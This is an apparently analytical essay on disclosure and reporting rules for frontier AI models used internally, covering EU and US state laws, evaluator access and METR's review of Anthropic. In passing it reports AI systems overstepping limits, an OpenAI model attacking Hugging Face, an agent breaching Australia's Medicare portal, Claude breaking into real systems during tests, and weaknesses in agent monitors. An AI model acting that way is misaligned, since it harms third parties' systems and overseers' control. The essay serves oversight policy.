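| Developer's statement (New York, Illinois) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Beforehand | State agency | Identifies the company, not its models |
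| Notification (EU AI Act) | Model meets 10^25 operations, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Disputed if never released |
| Model report (EU Code of Practice) | Placing on the market | At that time, with a possible extension | AI Office | Disputed |
| Serious incident report (EU Code of Practice) | Provider learns of its model's involvement | Two to 15 days | AI Office | Covered if the model is within the Act |
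| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Planned or current training above 10^26 operations | Ongoing | Federal government | Covered |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Government request | On request | Department of Energy | Covered, but hard to enforce |

New York's and Illinois's rules start on 1 January 2027.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and found three weaknesses that the rules and the bill share to varying degrees: their scope is unclear, compliance checks happen at fixed points although internal systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information they need to supervise internal use.

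The EU dispute is one example of unclear scope. Another is the undefined word "extensively" in the state laws, which determines when a company must review its risk assessments before using a model internally. This may matter less than it seems, because the quarterly summaries cover any internal use whose risk the company has assessed, whether or not the use is extensive. The computing threshold now looks like a larger gap, though in January 2026 outsiders had little reason to think that a developer could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

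Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be considerably more capable. Under the state laws, the company defines in its own framework which modifications are substantial enough to need a new disclosure, so it can treat each change as minor.

If a developer's framework counts only updates that add at least two points on a capability index, five one-point updates would require nothing, even though together they equal about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Adding small improvements together until they reach the threshold, as annawang proposes for waiting periods, would fix this with little extra burden.

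The EU's Code is more flexible because it calls for a new report when a company has reason to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. The Code's examples of such changes include access to more tools and more computation during use. But the company still makes that judgement, and it can misjudge many small changes just as easily.

Regulators often need to know about a model before they can demand information about it. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials can't compel a company to disclose the facts that would bring it under the law until the law already covers it. The problem is worst in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, where disclosure depends entirely on a request. New York's disclosure statement partly solves the problem by identifying the companies.

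Officials can easily identify the companies, since only a handful train such models and most are well known. They are much less likely to know that a particular company has a new model. Officials could learn this from the state summaries, but the summaries don't have to include test data, and neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify them. Illinois, which passed its law after the study appeared, will require outside audits from 2028.

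### The invented model under California and EU law

The hypothetical developer starts pretraining on 1 November 2026. It gives the model to 20 engineers in California on 8 February 2027, extends access to the whole company, including an office in Dublin, on 22 February, and releases the model on 1 June. It is a large developer that has signed the EU's Code and plans to sell the model in Europe. The training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. The company sends California its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, and no serious incidents occur.

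| Date | Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Pretraining starts | Nothing due | Two-week limit is running |
| 15 November | Two weeks into pretraining | Nothing due | Notification due by now |
| 8 February 2027 | First internal use | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 22 February | Company-wide access | Nothing due | Model report due, but only on the broad reading |
| 1 March | Test shows a threshold capability | Nothing due | Update probably due, on the broad reading |
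| 31 March | Quarter ends | Confidential summary of any internal-use assessment | Nothing due |
| 1 June | Public release | Transparency report due | Model report due on the narrow reading |

The EU deadline is 15 November if the company knew on the first day of training that the model would pass 10^25 operations, and earlier if it knew before then. Counting from the day the model actually passed the threshold would move the deadline only to 19 November. At a steady pace over the 92 days of training, the model would pass the threshold after 5% of the run, on 5 November.

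On 1 April 2027, two months before release, the different recipients would know the following:

| Recipient | That the model exists | That staff use it | The result of the 1 March test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | No | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably, if the summary distinguishes between models | Probably | Only if a finished assessment includes it |
| EU AI Office, narrow reading | Yes, since November | No | No |
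| EU AI Office, broad reading | Yes, since November | Yes, since 22 February | Probably, through an updated report |

The public could read the company's general safety framework, but no law would have required the company to mention this model. The AI Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission has to protect trade secrets and might well leave out an unannounced model. If the company discloses nothing voluntarily, the model remains undisclosed to the public for the full 113 days from first internal use.

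California's office could learn of the model after 51 days, but the company has considerable control over the timing. The summary can wait until 30 June if the company finishes its risk assessment on 2 April instead of 30 March, or if it chooses a six-monthly schedule that ends in June. In either case, the office first learns of the model's internal risks 29 days after the public can use it. New York's and Illinois's offices, which would also be receiving summaries by then, could refuse the six-monthly schedule but couldn't prevent the late assessment.

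The EU's notification arrives 85 days before internal use begins, earlier than any other report in this example. But on 1 April, an official relying on it would know only that the company had trained a large model, because a test revealed the dangerous capability three and a half months after the notification was due.

If the model had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, it would fall below California's threshold. California would not require the company to produce a summary in March or a transparency report in June, even if the test on 1 March had given the same result. The EU's rules would still apply.

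If the company cancelled the release, California's office would keep receiving confidential summaries as long as the company used the model and assessed its risks. The public would never be entitled to a report. In the EU, the broad reading would still require the model report from February, while on the narrow reading the AI Office might have only the original notice. A company that had never planned to sell the model could argue that it didn't have to give that notice either.

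## Who is told, what early disclosure costs, and how compliance is checked

A system card published on launch day tells competitors little. A report filed when staff first use a model, or when training starts, is more valuable to everyone who reads it, including rivals and thieves. The earlier developers must disclose, the more it matters who receives the information. Under the EU's rules, officials would hear of the invented model 198 days before the public could use it. Telling only officials is a reasonable precaution if wider disclosure would do serious harm, but is otherwise hard to defend.

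### The case against secrecy, and the reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal on capability disclosure, argued in 2025 that companies shouldn't build highly advanced AI in secret, because secrecy leaves safety to a small group of insiders who may share the same blind spots and concentrates power among very few people. He wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements and let employees describe how the company uses its models. He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have heavily monitored access to every model in internal use, so they could look for flaws and study alignment.

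Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to go about as fast as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which the US government kept secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That example doesn't show that secrecy was worthless, because the Soviet Union, despite its excellent spies, tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

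Critics replied that disclosure would speed up other American companies, which spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the United States. Disclosure can show rivals which line of research works and help them raise very large investments by proving that the goal is within reach. If rivals can also query the model, they can train their own models on its answers (distillation).

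The most serious drawback of an early trigger is probably that it shows competitors which research works. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. OpenAI's success plausibly helped DeepSeek's researchers decide what to focus on, though they may already have been close to a comparable model.

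Early disclosure probably has little effect on investment by now. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, and rivals don't need a regulatory filing to persuade investors that AI is advancing. Distillation is a risk of giving people access to a model, so it is an objection to giving Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers access but not to requiring written reports. Defenders of access think close monitoring could deal with most misuse. If each researcher held 20 conversations a day, a small team could use AI to help review 0.1% of them, or 200 a day. Monitoring is harder for helpful-only models, because a safety researcher's request for dangerous material looks much like an attacker's.

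The leak argument is also more persuasive against one company disclosing alone than against a law that binds them all. Under a common rule, every company gives away information and receives some in return. It then matters whether a company with a comfortable lead would give up some of it for safety. Anthropic has done so at least once, if Amodei is right that it lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos class, and that is a reason not to shrink leads carelessly. Compulsory disclosure would also put companies with good security at a greater disadvantage, because they would otherwise leak less, and such companies are probably more careful in general.

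The best argument for telling the public is that industry insiders and investors mostly know already, while everyone else can dismiss what they hear as hype. For example, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this led many people to expect faster progress. Their surprise puzzled him because people inside the companies had been loudly making similar claims. Those who were surprised evidently needed an independent source before they believed such claims. Public attention could still backfire, and one participant in the 2025 exchange put the chance that it would reduce safety spending on balance at 2% to 20%.

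### Theft, share prices and staff time

Early disclosure can help thieves as well as competitors. A spy agency that learns a company has a far stronger unreleased model knows what to steal and can guess how long it has before the release.

Each recipient of a report gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered the incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

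If six bodies hold confidential reports on a company's internal models, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. A rule-maker can limit the damage by having companies send test results to agencies but keep weights and training methods on their own premises, where inspectors can examine them.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, early disclosure to a select group also creates a risk of insider trading. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Such news can move the share price, so an official or evaluator who learns it months early could profit from trading. Insider-trading laws forbid this, and Anthropic's *An update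 on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. Telling everyone at once would also move the price, but it would give nobody a head start, whereas each person told before the public must be trusted not to trade.

Staff time is a smaller cost. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic also had to gather data and decide what to redact, but a company of its size can afford that. People who can do METR's part of the work are much scarcer.

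### Telling some people more than others

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose "differential disclosure", which gives recipients different amounts of detail. The main options differ in what the public learns and whom it has to trust.

| Remedy | What the public gets | What rivals can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the fact, keep the method secret | Notice that a model has reached a capability | That the goal is reachable | Little evidence to check |
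| Redact the report | Conclusions and some evidence | A little more | The company chooses what to remove |
| Report confidentially to government | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless it leaks | Officials may lack the staff to use it |
| Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators' conclusions | Little, unless it leaks | Access depends on the company |
| Publish after a delay | The full report, late | Older information | The warning may come too late |

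Kolt and Brass would also remove the developer's name from reports that could damage its reputation, much as Ball and Kokotajlo suggested for notices of new capabilities.

Redaction can be harmless. According to Lucas Sato, METR removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. None of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers could know that only because METR had seen everything. METR also worked from an unredacted copy for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and discussed the redactions in the public version.

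A company can also minimize redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to judge but relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about risk. Evaluators should probably have to judge omissions as well as redactions.

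Officials have powers that evaluators and journalists lack, but a confidential report is useful to them only if they can understand it and respond. Kolt and Brass want governments to fund that capacity. They also suggest a safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report. It should let a company report that its model broke out of a test environment without creating new evidence against itself, but it would have to be narrow enough to leave the company liable for the damage the model did.

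Any of these remedies can include later publication. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers, a reason that weakens as rivals catch up. For example, a rule could make redactions expire after nine months unless the company showed that the information was still sensitive.

### Sharing models or research with rivals

Some proposals would deliberately give rivals the information that companies want to protect. A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would require a company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing labs. A model that is very good at AI research would then give its maker no edge over those labs, so companies would have less reason to race to build one.

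Suppose lab A's best internal model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and lab B's makes its research 1.5 times as fast. A's research then goes a third faster than B's. If A improves its model so that its research is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, it goes two-thirds faster than B's. Under the sharing rule, both labs can use A's model, so A gains nothing on B by paying for the improvement. It would do better to spend the money on something it can keep to itself, such as training data.

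In the same example, however, the labs' combined speed rises from 3.5 to 4 as soon as B gets access. The proposal's author accepts that the rule would probably speed up the field in the short term by letting labs that had fallen behind compete again. Companies would also keep building strong coding models because customers pay for them. The rule might weaken the motive to race over several years, but it would make the race closer and faster at first, which is a bad tradeoff if the next year or two is the most dangerous period.

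Enforcement would also be awkward, because A could give B a weakened version or charge an absurd price. An auditor could catch the substitution by comparing hashes of the weights, much as in annawang's scheme, but would find it harder to judge a fair price. The proposal still has a safety benefit, because rivals' safety teams are skilled and motivated critics. They might have found problems in OpenAI's unreleased model before it attacked Hugging Face.

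The AI Futures Project goes much further and proposes what it calls total research transparency. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a researcher at an AI company can see, such as training code or model designs, and run any experiment the researcher can run. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay protected. The policy is part of a proposed agreement for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Each country would see the other's research and could press for a ban on anything it thought too dangerous.

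A lead in ideas would then disappear almost at once. Computing power would remain an advantage, but the plan also regulates competition over it. Researchers at rival companies could check whether a developer was keeping the rules without having to guess in advance which documents to request. But companies would give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Total transparency depends on governments having already agreed to slow down. Without that agreement, developers who had accepted no limits would get every new method, and the race would probably speed up.

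### How outsiders would learn of a violation

Outsiders can easily spot a missing system card, as they did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they can't see a model cross a threshold in a company's internal test. To learn of that, a regulator has to rely on the company's records and employees.

Even the victim of an incident may not learn of it until the developer discloses it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the government heard about it only in September. The delay was between nine and 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A duty to report only catastrophes would not have shortened the delay, and a deadline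 that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it little reason to look for incidents.

Companies can miss incidents even when they search for them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

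Employees will often be the first to know about a hidden result, so rules on internal models depend heavily on whether those employees can speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

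The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent and what they had permission to share. Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious, because the boundary between briefing an evaluator and leaking is evidently unclear. California's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, so the uncertainty remains. A rule that relies on outside evaluators should also protect employees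 who answer their questions honestly.

Penalties for false statements deter outright lies better than they deter careful wording that tells readers less. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

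The public sentence would be hard to call false, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close Anthropic was to its safety framework's threshold, which depends on a doubling. Under a rule requiring disclosure when a company cannot rule out having crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to disclose in August that it might already have crossed this one.

A fine also has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping quiet, given the chance of being caught. If hiding a result for three months is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of being caught is 25%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Kolt and Brass would punish negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. That could work better than a small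 fine, because the company would have to earn its own money back.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors can compare test logs, access records and the dates on which managers saw results, so audits suit rules with clear deadlines. But if a company hides a result at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average. A developer improving its models at 28 points a year would gain 14 points in that time. Yearly audits may therefore deter companies from hiding results, but they will usually come too late to serve as a warning.

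### METR's work at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can examine evidence as it appears. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their publications, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

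METR agreed to do its October review before the new terms existed. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

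Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A risk that is low because a model's capabilities are limited may not stay low for long. When their review came out on 20 October, most Anthropic employees had had access to a newer model, Model 4, for several weeks.

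For the November assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the material they saw included internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

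METR's estimated doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the index gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

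METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI has added about 0.8 if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and about 0.32 if it has risen only to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

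Readers can check little of the reasoning in METR's report because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

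Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and didn't see the unredacted report. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused the speed-up. METR's reasons for believing this were redacted, so even Cotra had to accept them without being able to check them.

Cotra also worked out that a doubling would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because they are only one input into a model's capabilities. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. The match is weak support, since METR warned in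 May that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers.

METR published its October review uncut, even though the terms allowed a veto. In November, however, most of METR's best evidence was cut. The difference in subject matter probably explains this. Criticism of safety monitoring may embarrass a company, but figures on how it accelerates research could help its competitors. Outsiders who want early warning of automated AI research need the information that companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give officials the full report without making it public.

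Anthropic also limited what METR could study. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. A cap on capabilities research like the one elifland and romeo discuss couldn't be enforced without such a check, so a regulator shouldn't let the company decide whether the check happens.

Gyges argued in September that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because any authority it has over the company lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also argued that METR has too few people, that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is generous, because they have legal powers that METR lacks.

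METR's later conduct partly addresses this. It published harsh criticism in October, and in November it disclosed the redactions and the dropped check. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. However, none of this gives METR any power, and METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

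The shortage of evaluators is just as serious. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so one non-profit's mistakes could affect judgements about much of the industry. In a separate exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If it showed the redacted evidence to a second team, that team could test METR's conclusions without giving anything to competitors.

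Embedded evaluators could also do the simpler job of recording when employees start using a model and when a test first shows a threshold capability, since they are well placed to see both. Rivals would learn little from these dates, but anyone could use them to check whether a company had met its deadline. Anthropic has already let METR publish a chart that dates its internal models, so it has accepted that those dates can be public.
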